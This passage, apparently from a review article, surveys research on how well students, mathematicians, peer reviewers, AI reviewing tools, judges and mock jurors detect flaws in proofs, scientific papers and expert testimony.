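A reader who rejects a flawed proof may not have found the flaw. In a 2005 study by Lara Alcock and Keith Weber, 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that six of them rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. The other four might have rejected a sound proof just as readily. The success rate is 46% if every rejection counts, but 15% if only rejections with a legitimate reason count.

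Layout can mislead readers too. Weber describes a 1989 study by Gary Martin and Guershon Harel in which trainee primary school teachers often accepted flawed proofs written in the two columns traditional in American geometry classes but rejected valid ones written as paragraphs. Eric Knuth found in 2002 that many of the 16 experienced secondary school teachers he interviewed were also prepared to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

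In *Differences in Students' Beliefs and Knowledge Regarding Mathematical Proof*, Ruiz, Roh and colleagues (2023) told students that each proof they saw was valid but might prove something other than the theorem printed with it. The four students who had not taken a university course on proof checked whether each line followed from the one before, and often tried a few numbers. They did not consistently check whether the proof started from the right assumption and ended with the right conclusion, so they could accept a proof of the converse. The eight more experienced students usually noticed the mismatch. One explained the difference between a theorem and its converse by saying that if an animal is a blue jay, it is a bird, but a bird need not be a blue jay.

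Few readers would confuse those two statements about birds, so the beginners could probably reason well enough in general. They may not have thought to compare the proof's first and last lines with the theorem. Selden and Selden suspect that students could learn this check fairly easily, because it doesn't require deep understanding of the mathematics. If so, it could also help lay judges, though it would not help them find a false statement in the middle of a proof.

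AI systems have made the same kind of mistake. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) gives an example in which a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed the conclusion it had to prove, and another AI model, acting as the judge, caught the circular reasoning. Models have improved greatly since then, but a circular proof from a fluent model could be harder for a student to catch than the attempts above, because it would probably lack the clumsy notation that made those look suspicious.

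### Pupils who write proofs and choose between them

In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) compared how high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds wrote proofs with how the same pupils judged arguments. The pupils wrote their own proofs, then chose which of several arguments they would use themselves and which they thought would get the best mark.

In their own proofs, the pupils mostly relied on examples. A pupil might try to show that two even numbers always have an even sum by adding 2 and 4, then 6 and 8. Yet most of the pupils knew that examples have limits. They recognized a higher standard than they could meet in their own writing, as one would expect if evaluating arguments is easier than producing them.

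The pupils' choices also show that a preference can measure something other than soundness. Many pupils chose algebraic arguments as the ones likely to get the best mark. For their own use, they preferred non-algebraic arguments that they could evaluate and that explained why the claim was true. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, add that pupils expected algebra to score well even when it was mathematical nonsense. The pupils seem to have thought algebra would impress teachers, without necessarily finding it convincing themselves. The most successful pupils wrote their proofs in everyday language.

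Recognizing that examples cannot prove a general claim is a modest test of someone's ability to evaluate arguments, because it is easier than finding a wrong step in an argument that uses general reasoning. In Weber's 2010 study of successful undergraduates, few thought that examples could prove such a claim, but many accepted invalid arguments that used general reasoning.

### How mathematicians read the same proofs

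Inglis and Alcock showed the four attempts from Selden and Selden's study, along with two longer arguments, to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. One of the longer arguments is an attempted proof that infinitely many prime numbers, such as 5, 13 and 17, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This is true, but the argument relies on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3.

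| Argument | Students who accepted it | Mathematicians who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 11 of 18 | 7 of 12 |
| Missing reason | 4 of 18 | 5 of 12 |
| Odd and even numbers | 9 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Assumed conclusion | 11 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Infinitely many primes | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Calculus | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |

Three of these arguments contain clear mistakes: the one about odd and even numbers, the one about primes, and the one that assumes its conclusion. The mathematicians rejected them every time, while the students accepted them 28 times out of 54. Comparing these verdicts with those on the sound proof gives a discrimination score of about 0.55 for the students and 0.79 for the mathematicians. The whole difference comes from the flawed arguments, since the mathematicians were no more willing than the students to accept the sound proof. The scores are rough because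 the comparison includes only one sound proof.

The difference in total reading time between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so reading for longer doesn't seem to explain why the mathematicians did better. An eye tracker showed that both groups spent about six minutes looking at formulas. This was 55% of the students' reading time but 45% of the mathematicians', because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where most of the logic is. The mathematicians also looked from one line to another about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, they were especially likely to look back at the previous line when a step needed a reason that the text didn't give. The students did this too, but much less.

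Perhaps the mathematicians were working out the missing reasons. Eye movements show where people looked but not what they were thinking, and a student who copied the movements would still need to think of testing the number 9. In other subjects, teaching students to explain each step of a text to themselves as they read has improved learning, and Inglis and Alcock suggest trying this with proofs. But those results concern understanding correct texts, so we don't yet know whether the habit helps students find errors.

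Weber recorded eight mathematicians thinking aloud as they read the same four attempts and some harder proofs. Seven of them usually checked the assumptions and overall structure before the individual steps. One of the four attempts assumes its conclusion. One mathematician rejected it after reading only as far as line 2, whereas half of Selden and Selden's students had accepted it on first reading.

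The mathematicians used shortcuts as well. Across all the proofs, they had to judge a step 225 times. They accepted the step immediately in 122 cases, rejected it in 20 and could not decide in six. In the other 77, they accepted it only after thinking it through. They wrote something close to a full proof in only 15 of those 77 cases, relied on an informal argument in 33, and used examples alone in 19. One mathematician accepted a general claim about even powers of 3 after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim was true, and Weber argues that the mathematicians' knowledge of numbers helped them see when such a check was good enough. A beginner without that knowledge has less reason to trust a single example.

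Mathematicians can also struggle to check proofs just outside their own fields. None of the eight specialized in number theory, and four could not decide whether a step in a published number theory proof was justified. Some said they would give a colleague more benefit of the doubt than a student when a step puzzled them, similar to how an expert's name influences readers who are unsure about an argument.

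People's accounts of how they read proofs are weaker evidence than their behavior. Several mathematicians in Weber's study said that they first skim a proof to get an overview. But in Inglis and Alcock's study, mathematicians used on average half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her recorded eye movements did not match this description. The proofs were short, so people may skim longer ones. Students in Selden and Selden's study also described a careful, thorough way of checking proofs, but their first verdicts did not match that description.

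### Error or a difference of standards

Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected the proof that Selden and Selden considered sound. One said that the writer had most of the ingredients but had put them in the wrong order and hadn't explained them well. This mathematician may have been marking the presentation as well as the logic.

The attempt with the missing reason is a clearer example of experts disagreeing when none of them has overlooked anything. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that a standard theorem would fill the gap: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. Five rejected the attempt, two accepted it, and one said it depended on whether the student's class had already proved the theorem. They understood the argument in the same way but disagreed about what a student may take for granted.

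The calculus argument is harder to classify. The usual rule for integrating xᵏ gives xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1), which fails when k = −1 because it divides by zero. The argument subtracts a constant to get (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), then lets k approach −1. For x = 2, this expression is 0.718 when k = −0.9 and 0.696 when k = −0.99, and its limit is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. So the argument reaches the right answer, that the integral of 1/x is the logarithm of x plus a constant.

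The mathematicians split six to six on whether the argument was valid. One worried that it left logarithms and powers of e undefined, since some definitions would make the reasoning circular or incomplete. Another thought it was probably valid but had a lot of hidden assumptions. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that taking the limit before integrating gives the same result as taking it afterwards, which is true here but not for every function.

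If the people who accepted the argument had only missed a problem, they should change their minds when someone points it out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* with 109 research mathematicians, who also disagreed substantially about a proof in undergraduate calculus. Most of those who had accepted the proof still accepted it after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, as one might expect if the two fields have different standards.

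Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Stubbornness could explain part of the result, because people don't like to reverse a verdict they have just given. Some mathematicians may also have overlooked a problem in the proof. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular problem, while the others could only say they hadn't found one.

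The disagreement seems to be confined to certain kinds of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They also knew that many colleagues might not share their view of these two.

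Mathematicians can agree closely when they don't have to classify proofs as valid or invalid. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same statement and found very high agreement about how well each one explained it. A proof can explain well and still have a gap, so this doesn't show that mathematicians would also agree when ranking proofs by rigour. But it fits the idea that some of their disputes are about how much detail to demand.

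Arguments with mistakes like the one about the number 9 are therefore better for testing lay judges than arguments with gaps. A student who accepts the argument about primes is clearly wrong, but one who accepts the calculus argument agrees with half of the experts.

### Students who discuss their answers

In peer instruction, a teaching method that the physicist Eric Mazur made popular, students answer a question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and then answer again. The share of right answers nearly always rises. Tullis and Goldstone cite introductory computer science courses in which it rose on 70 of 71 questions. But students who copy a confident neighbour would produce the same improvement.

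Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, tested whether genetics students had learned anything by giving them a second question to answer alone, on the same idea in a different setting. In a commentary on the study, Bruff (2009) reports that across 16 pairs of questions, 52% of students answered the first question correctly before discussion and 68% afterwards, and 73% answered the second correctly.

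Of the students who were wrong at first, 42% switched to the right answer. In a class of 100, that would be about 20 of 48 students. Since the number of right answers rose by only 16, about four of the 52 who started out right must have switched to a wrong one. Students were therefore about five times as likely to switch from wrong to right (42%) as from right to wrong (8%). Of those who switched to the right answer, 77% then got the second question right on their own, so most of them had probably done more than copy.

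On the hardest questions, 16% of students were right at first, 32% after discussion and 54% on the second question. Copying can't explain the last figure, because far fewer students had the right answer to copy. However, the researchers classified questions as hard by how few students got the first one right. A pair of questions could be classified as hard partly because the first was harder than the second, and scores would then rise even if nobody learned anything. Bruff also notes that it would help to have a comparison group of students who spent the same time thinking alone about the first question.

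Smith and colleagues found that discussion helped even in groups where no one knew the right answer at first. This is evidence about producing arguments more than judging them. No one in these groups could begin by presenting a correct argument for the others to judge, so the students had to work one out together, as some groups did with Wason's four cards. They may have judged one another's partial ideas, but the scores don't measure how well they did so.

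Students still benefit from an expert's sound explanation after discussion. A later study, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), found that students learned substantially more from discussion followed by the teacher's explanation than from either alone. Even the strongest students gained nothing from the explanation alone. Perhaps arguing about a question first shows students which part of the explanation they need.

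These students had advantages that a juror lacks. They were taking a course in the subject, the questions were about ideas from that course, and their neighbours had no reason to mislead them. A group that lacks the idea it needs can give more wrong answers after discussion, as the schoolchildren did with the spinning wheel.

### What agreement with the teacher means

Students also mark each other's written work, and researchers often judge the accuracy of those marks by how closely they correlate with the teacher's. A high correlation means that students and teachers rank the work in a similar order, but students may still accept unsound work or reject sound work.

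Suppose a teacher gives five proofs 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points out of 10, and a student gives the same proofs 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The student ranks the proofs in the same order as the teacher, and the correlation between their marks is 1. But if the pass mark is 6, the teacher fails two of the proofs and the student fails none. A correlation also tends to be higher when the quality of the work varies widely, because telling a blank page from a complete proof is much easier than telling a correct proof from one with a false step in the middle.

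A teacher's mark can also be wrong. Teachers can accept flawed proofs, as Knuth found, and mathematicians disagree about some valid ones. If a teacher and a student both like neat algebra, their marks will agree even if neither has checked it. Healy and Hoyles's pupils expected their teachers to reward different proofs from the ones they themselves found convincing. A pupil who used that expectation to mark a classmate's proof could predict the teacher's mark fairly well without judging whether the proof was sound.

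## Peer review trials with errors planted in manuscripts

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, the editor usually asks two or three researchers in the field to report its faults and say whether it deserves publication. This process, called peer review, is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of the faults the reviewers should have found. In the 1990s, editors of medical journals began to get around this by planting errors in a paper, sending it to their usual reviewers, and counting how many of the errors each report mentioned.

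Many of these reviewers run studies like the ones they review and could have written a sound version of the paper, so the trials test whether people who can produce good work reliably notice the faults in bad work. If the two abilities depend on the same skill, as Kruger and Dunning argued, reviewers should do well.

### The first trials

William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious paper to all the reviewers of the Annals of Emergency Medicine (*Who reviews the reviewers?*, 1998). The paper reported that the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Beginners reading proofs often miss a similar mismatch, but these reviewers were experienced doctors and researchers.

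Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied typically commented on two of the weaknesses, and none on more than five. The results first appeared in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, and the full trial was published the next year.

Some of these reviewers saw the authors' names and others didn't, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition clearly changed how many weaknesses they found. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the study, and did about as well as the others. So it is unlikely that the scores were low because reviewers took an experiment less seriously than real work.

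### Training reviewers at the BMJ

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers. They took three published reports of randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. The trials concerned ways of organizing medical work, a subject that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow. They disguised the papers and planted nine major and five minor errors in each.

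Reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, read the first paper before any training. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received exercises to do at home, and a third got no training. All three groups read the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third paper about six months later.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed the results of the trial's 607 reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so many reviewers probably found one major error or none, while some found five or more.

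Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, where something other than chance influenced who got the treatment. For example, if a clinic treats everyone who comes on Monday and uses Tuesday's patients for comparison, staff can steer sicker patients towards one of the days. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context. These probably include errors about why the trial was needed, which a reviewer can't find by following the method step by step.

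The table shows the average number of major errors that each group found after the training.

| | No training | Home exercises | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third, their advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' initial scores. The trained reviewers' scores did not fall, but the untrained reviewers partly caught up, perhaps because they had practised on two bad papers or because the third paper's errors were easier to find. Weaker reviewers had also dropped out. Those who completed only the first review had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

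The papers were so poor that reviewers should have recommended rejecting all of them. For the second paper, 92% of the home-exercise group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Since the trial included no sound papers, we can't tell from these figures whether training helped reviewers tell good papers from bad or only made them harsher. The error counts are better evidence, because reviewers had to name the fault. But Schroter and colleagues did not count mistaken objections, and a reviewer who objects to almost everything will name more of the planted errors.

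Of the 141 reviewers who gave their opinion of the training workshop, 81% thought it would improve their reviews. But when editors rated the reviews of the second paper on a five-point scale, the workshop group averaged 2.72 and the untrained group 2.56. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

Other trials have been no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found that training, mentoring and feedback had no clear effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from a larger set of studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Longer training might help more. Reviewers who have studied epidemiology or statistics tend to write better reviews, but people who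 choose those subjects may already have been more careful readers.

### Stopping at a fatal flaw

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had reviewed a paper for the BMJ without knowing that it contained eight planted errors. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She thinks many reviewers would do the same, and objects that the journal treated reviewing as a technical search for errors rather than as a matter of scholarly judgement.

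This habit doesn't seem to explain the low scores. It would lead reviewers who recommended rejection to list fewer errors than those who wanted the paper revised, since authors need a full list to revise. But in the study by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revision reported 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper reported 17%. The BMJ reviewers who recommended rejection also found more errors than those who did not.

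This comparison can't rule out that reviewers who recommended rejection stopped listing errors early. Noticing more errors makes a reviewer more likely to recommend rejection, so a reviewer who saw six errors and listed three could still outscore a careless reviewer who saw only one. The scores may well understate what the better reviewers noticed.

But the habit of stopping at a fatal flaw can't explain how reviewers scored when they thought the paper was publishable or could be made so, because they hadn't found such a flaw. For each BMJ paper, fewer than 40% of these reviewers reported the biased randomization, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection. Reviewers who thought the first paper was publishable or could be made so were 30% of those who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who left after one review.

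Greenhalgh's objection is also a reason to judge reviewers by their recommendations instead of the errors they list. By that measure, the untrained BMJ reviewers did fairly well, since 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But that figure could also reflect general scepticism, because there are no reviews of the original papers to compare it with.

Reading several reports helps an editor if different reviewers notice different errors, but the gain is smaller because some errors are harder to spot than others. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching any given error, three reviewers would together catch 66% of the errors on average (1 − 0.7³). Suppose instead that three of nine errors each have a 70% chance of being caught and the other six each have a 10% chance. One reviewer still catches 30% on average, but three together catch only about half. Most of the errors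 they miss will be the harder ones, so adding more reviewers of the same kind is an inefficient way to find them.

### The same methods with a different result

Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether a paper's result affects how closely reviewers examine it. They wrote two versions of a report on a well-designed randomized trial, one in which the treatment made a difference and one in which it didn't. The methods sections were identical, and according to Science News' *Journal bias*, each version contained five subtle planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals to one of the versions, and 210 returned reviews.

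Of the reviewers who saw the positive result, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who saw the no-difference result. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version, according to the abstract as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also gave the identical methods a higher score in the positive version (8.24 compared with 7.53).

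Part of the difference in errors may come from what reviewers chose to write down. Someone who has decided against a paper needs reasons, and may mention faults they would have let pass in a paper they liked. A reviewer could also reasonably worry more about some faults when a trial finds no effect, because a trial with too few patients can easily miss a real one. Neither explanation justifies giving the same methods a lower score, because their quality doesn't depend on how the trial turned out.

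The students who read syllogisms about cigarettes were also more critical when they disliked the conclusion. An editor could keep the results from influencing how reviewers judge the methods by sending out the methods first and the results later. That would not solve the larger problem, though, because even the reviewers who saw the less welcome result missed more than four of the five errors on average.

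### A question for each possible gap

Reviewers might miss errors because they don't think to look for them. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested a tool that shows reviewers what to check. It is based on CONSORT, a widely used checklist of what a report of a randomized trial should contain. For each item, reviewers answer specific yes-or-no questions about whether the report gives the necessary information. They also compare the trial's main outcome with the one the researchers registered in advance. A team that had registered pain after six months might report pain after six weeks because that result looked better.

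Chauvin and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial. Each completed a short online course and then used the tool on one real manuscript, ideally within half an hour. The study compared the junior researchers' answers with the journal reviewers' existing reports on the same manuscripts. No errors were planted. Instead, pairs of experts in systematic reviews, who regularly extract data from trial reports, decided which gaps in the manuscripts were real.

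| | Junior researchers with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched main outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The junior researchers caught far more gaps than usual review did, but also raised more false alarms. At these rates, a junior researcher with the tool would make about 3.4 correct flags and 1.6 false ones on a manuscript with four incomplete items and four complete ones. Usual review would make about 0.8 correct flags and 0.9 false ones.

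The junior researchers' discrimination score on the checklist items was about 0.73, compared with 0.48 for usual review, which is about the same as chance. Knowing which items the usual reviewers had complained about would therefore barely help an editor identify the incomplete ones. The usual reviewers may still have been able to tell which items were incomplete. Nobody had asked them to check every item, so their silence about one did not necessarily mean that they thought it was complete. However, the comparison favored them in one respect, because Chauvin and colleagues combined all the reports on each manuscript and counted an item as flagged if any reviewer had raised it.

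The tool seems to work because reviewers have to answer each question. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to consult reporting checklists probably make little or no difference. Specific questions also helped people in Shaw's study of everyday arguments. But Chauvin and colleagues tested the course and the tool together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

This kind of checklist finds missing information, not bad reasoning. A manuscript could fully describe how a trial assigned Monday's patients to the treatment, and it would satisfy the item on randomization even though the method was biased. The checklist's false alarms are also easier to resolve than most, because the authors can usually point to the sentence that the reviewer missed.

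### AI tools that flag errors

AI systems can now search papers for errors before a human reviewer reads them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran 11 AI systems or configurations on them. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. Human reviewers often overlook missing information too, which may be why a list of what a paper should include helps them so much.

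To test whether reviewers can judge such flags, experimenters would need to give them a mixture of true and false ones and record which they accepted. Experimenters have done something similar with AI critics of AI-written answers, but the nearest equivalent for scientific papers seems to be a planned trial. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this pilot, which will involve 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will write a review, then either receive AI feedback or work unaided for the same amount of time. The trial will measure whether the feedback helps them find major problems without leading them to raise mistaken ones.

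Researchers have already asked experts to check possible errors flagged by AI, though not in a trial of this kind. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker for objective mistakes in published AI research, such as wrong formulas and calculations. They examined 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). One paper, for example, described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of items when it had about 0.3 million, which a reader can confirm by looking up the dataset. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them.

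In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. The scientists judged 60% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions or lost track of material in long papers. But about a quarter of the problems they raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

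The experts rejected many of the AI criticisms, so they were not just approving everything. But both studies used the experts' verdicts as the answer key. If an expert accepted a plausible but false criticism, the study counted it as correct, so the results can't show how often this happened. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the people checking the flags had also built the checker.

The popularity of AI reviews is even weaker evidence. The organizers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave participants AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The 5,834 responses show that people found the reviews useful, but an author or reviewer can think a criticism is accurate without having checked it.

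False alarms are also difficult to count automatically, because a paper with no planted errors may contain mistakes of its own. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also ran 12 AI reviewers on copies without the planted errors to see how often the reviewers raised false alarms. A checker built by Bianchi and colleagues flagged at least one mistake in 99% of 2,500 published papers, and most of the flags they examined were correct. A person therefore has to decide whether a flag on a clean copy is a false alarm or a real mistake.

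Checking criticisms takes time. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent an average of nine and a half minutes on each one. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the 10 papers to catch its 71 planted errors, or about 51 per paper. At the scientists' pace, a reviewer would need about eight hours to check the comments on one paper. Some comments would take only seconds to confirm, but a reviewer with only an afternoon would have to trust or ignore many of the others.

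## Mock trials with flawed expert testimony

Jurors usually lack the scientific training that peer reviewers can draw on when told of an error in a paper, yet American courts ask them to weigh scientific testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed their children's birth defects on a drug for morning sickness. The dispute over their experts reached the Supreme Court, which ruled that judges must screen scientific evidence for relevance and reliability before jurors hear it. Judges can ask whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, how often the method goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. The Court accepted that some weak science would get past judges, and relied on cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions about the burden of proof to protect jurors from it.

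Instructions about the burden of proof tell jurors how sure they must be before deciding for one side. Austin (2013) points out in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* that these instructions are unlikely to help jurors see what is wrong with a study. Cross-examination and opposing experts could help because both can expose a flaw. Psychologists test these two safeguards in mock trials, where volunteers read or hear an invented case with either sound or flawed testimony and give a verdict.

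### Flaws that jurors notice without help

In 2009, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez reported an experiment with three kinds of flaw. Adults eligible for jury service considered a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff's expert described her research. She had studied whether sexualized advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualized advertisements and others saw neutral ones, and a woman then interviewed each man. Each flawed version changed one thing:

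- **Missing control group.** All the men saw sexualized advertisements, so the expert could not know how they would have behaved otherwise.
- **Confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualized advertisements, and a different woman interviewed the rest. The men might have been reacting to the interviewer and not to the advertisements.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could affect how she treated him.

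Jurors rated the flawed research lower than the sound version only when the flaw was a missing control group. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found much the same with 223 adults eligible for jury service. In their child abuse case, a psychologist testified for the defence that suggestive questions can distort a witness's memory. He had arranged a health check for 200 ten-year-olds, who then answered questions about it. In the confounded version, the neutral questions were about what a medical student did during the check, and the misleading ones were about minor details, such as what the room looked like, so children might have made more mistakes on the misleading questions because minor details are harder to remember. Jurors did not rate this version clearly below the sound one. They also did not mark the study down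 when the interviewer knew what results the researchers expected.

Most of the jurors had taken in the relevant facts. Given two descriptions of the study, 86% of those who had read the confounded version chose the right one, and 90% of those who had read the version with experimenter bias knew what the interviewer had been told. Guessing would have produced 50%. They apparently knew how the researcher had run the study but didn't see why it mattered, so closer attention alone would not have helped them much. However, fewer than 60 people read each version, and these two versions were also not rated clearly higher than the one without a control group, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in ratings.

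Jurors may notice a missing control group more easily than a confound because people often ask "compared with what?" in everyday life. To recognize a confound, a juror has to find a difference between the groups that the expert doesn't point out, and then work out how it could have produced the result.

### What judges and lawyers catch

The judge is supposed to stop flawed research before a jury hears it. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges a summary of similar research for a harassment case and asked whether they would admit it. The judges would have admitted the sound study 17% of the time, the one without a control group 11%, the confounded one 17% and the one with experimenter bias 24%. The three flawed versions average about 17%, so overall the judges were as willing to admit flawed research as sound research. According to Austin, judges with some scientific training did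 rate the sound research as more admissible than the flawed research. They may have sought out that training because they were already interested in science.

Judges may have become stricter after the Daubert ruling without becoming better at telling good research from bad. Austin describes surveys of federal judges in which the share who had admitted expert testimony in their last civil trial fell from 75% in 1991 to 59% in 1998. Judges who excluded testimony mostly gave legal reasons, such as irrelevance, and seldom mentioned scientific weaknesses. However, an analysis of 693 criminal appeals found that judges admitted expert testimony about as often after the ruling as before.

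Cross-examination can expose a flaw only if a lawyer finds it first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes a study in which Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers the same research summaries that the judges had received. Almost all (95%) said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality. When they described how they would cross-examine the expert, they rarely mentioned design problems, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. If lawyers do the same in court, an attack on a study's methods does not by itself help jurors tell whether the study is flawed.

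Lawyers can also notice a problem but fail to expose it in their questions. Austin asked 95 lawyers to prepare for a case involving an intelligence test. When the test gave inconsistent scores, they rated it lower but did not write questions that would have revealed the inconsistency to a jury. When the problem was experimenter bias, their ratings did not fall, although some wrote questions that would have exposed it.

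### When someone points out the flaw

Most mock trials avoid this difficulty because the researchers, who know where the flaw is, write the criticism themselves. The results still conflict.

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) had students judge harassment research that either did or did not measure what it was supposed to. A study that recorded only how close men sat to women, for example, would not properly measure harassment. Some students heard a lawyer question the expert about her methods, and others heard questions about her qualifications. The questions about methods did not help students tell the good research from the bad. They relied on cues such as whether other scientists accepted the work.

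Austin and Kovera later tried a longer cross-examination and a simpler flaw. Their expert testified about eyewitnesses, and his study either had a control group or lacked one. Students who heard the lawyer attack only his credentials rated both versions highly. Those who heard detailed questions about the methods rated the study lower when it lacked a control group. Austin suggests that the questions mainly strengthened a distinction that students could already make to some extent.

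In a written child abuse trial, Levett and Kovera (2008) tested the effect of an opposing expert instead. The defence expert presented sound or flawed research, and the prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss that research, or one who criticized its methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert. The increase did not depend on whether the defence research was sound or whether the prosecution's expert criticized its methods, so the second witness made jurors more sceptical in general.

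| Experiment | Flaw | How jurors heard about it | Effect on jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera and colleagues, 1999 | Poor measure of the behavior in question | Cross-examination | No better at judging the research |
| Levett and Kovera, 2008 | Missing control group or confound | Opposing expert | More sceptical of sound and flawed research alike |
| Levett and Kovera, 2009 | Missing control group | Opposing expert | Better ratings of the research, but no effect on verdicts |
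| Austin, 2013 | Experimenter bias or inconsistent test scores | Cross-examination by a lawyer or judge | No better at judging the research |
| Austin and Kovera, 2015 | Missing control group | Longer cross-examination | Better ratings of the research |

Both successes in the table involved a missing control group, which jurors can sometimes notice without help. Criticism may work best when jurors already partly understand the problem. The length of the questioning may matter too, but Austin and Kovera changed both the length and the flaw from the 1999 experiment, so comparing the two experiments can't show which change made the difference.

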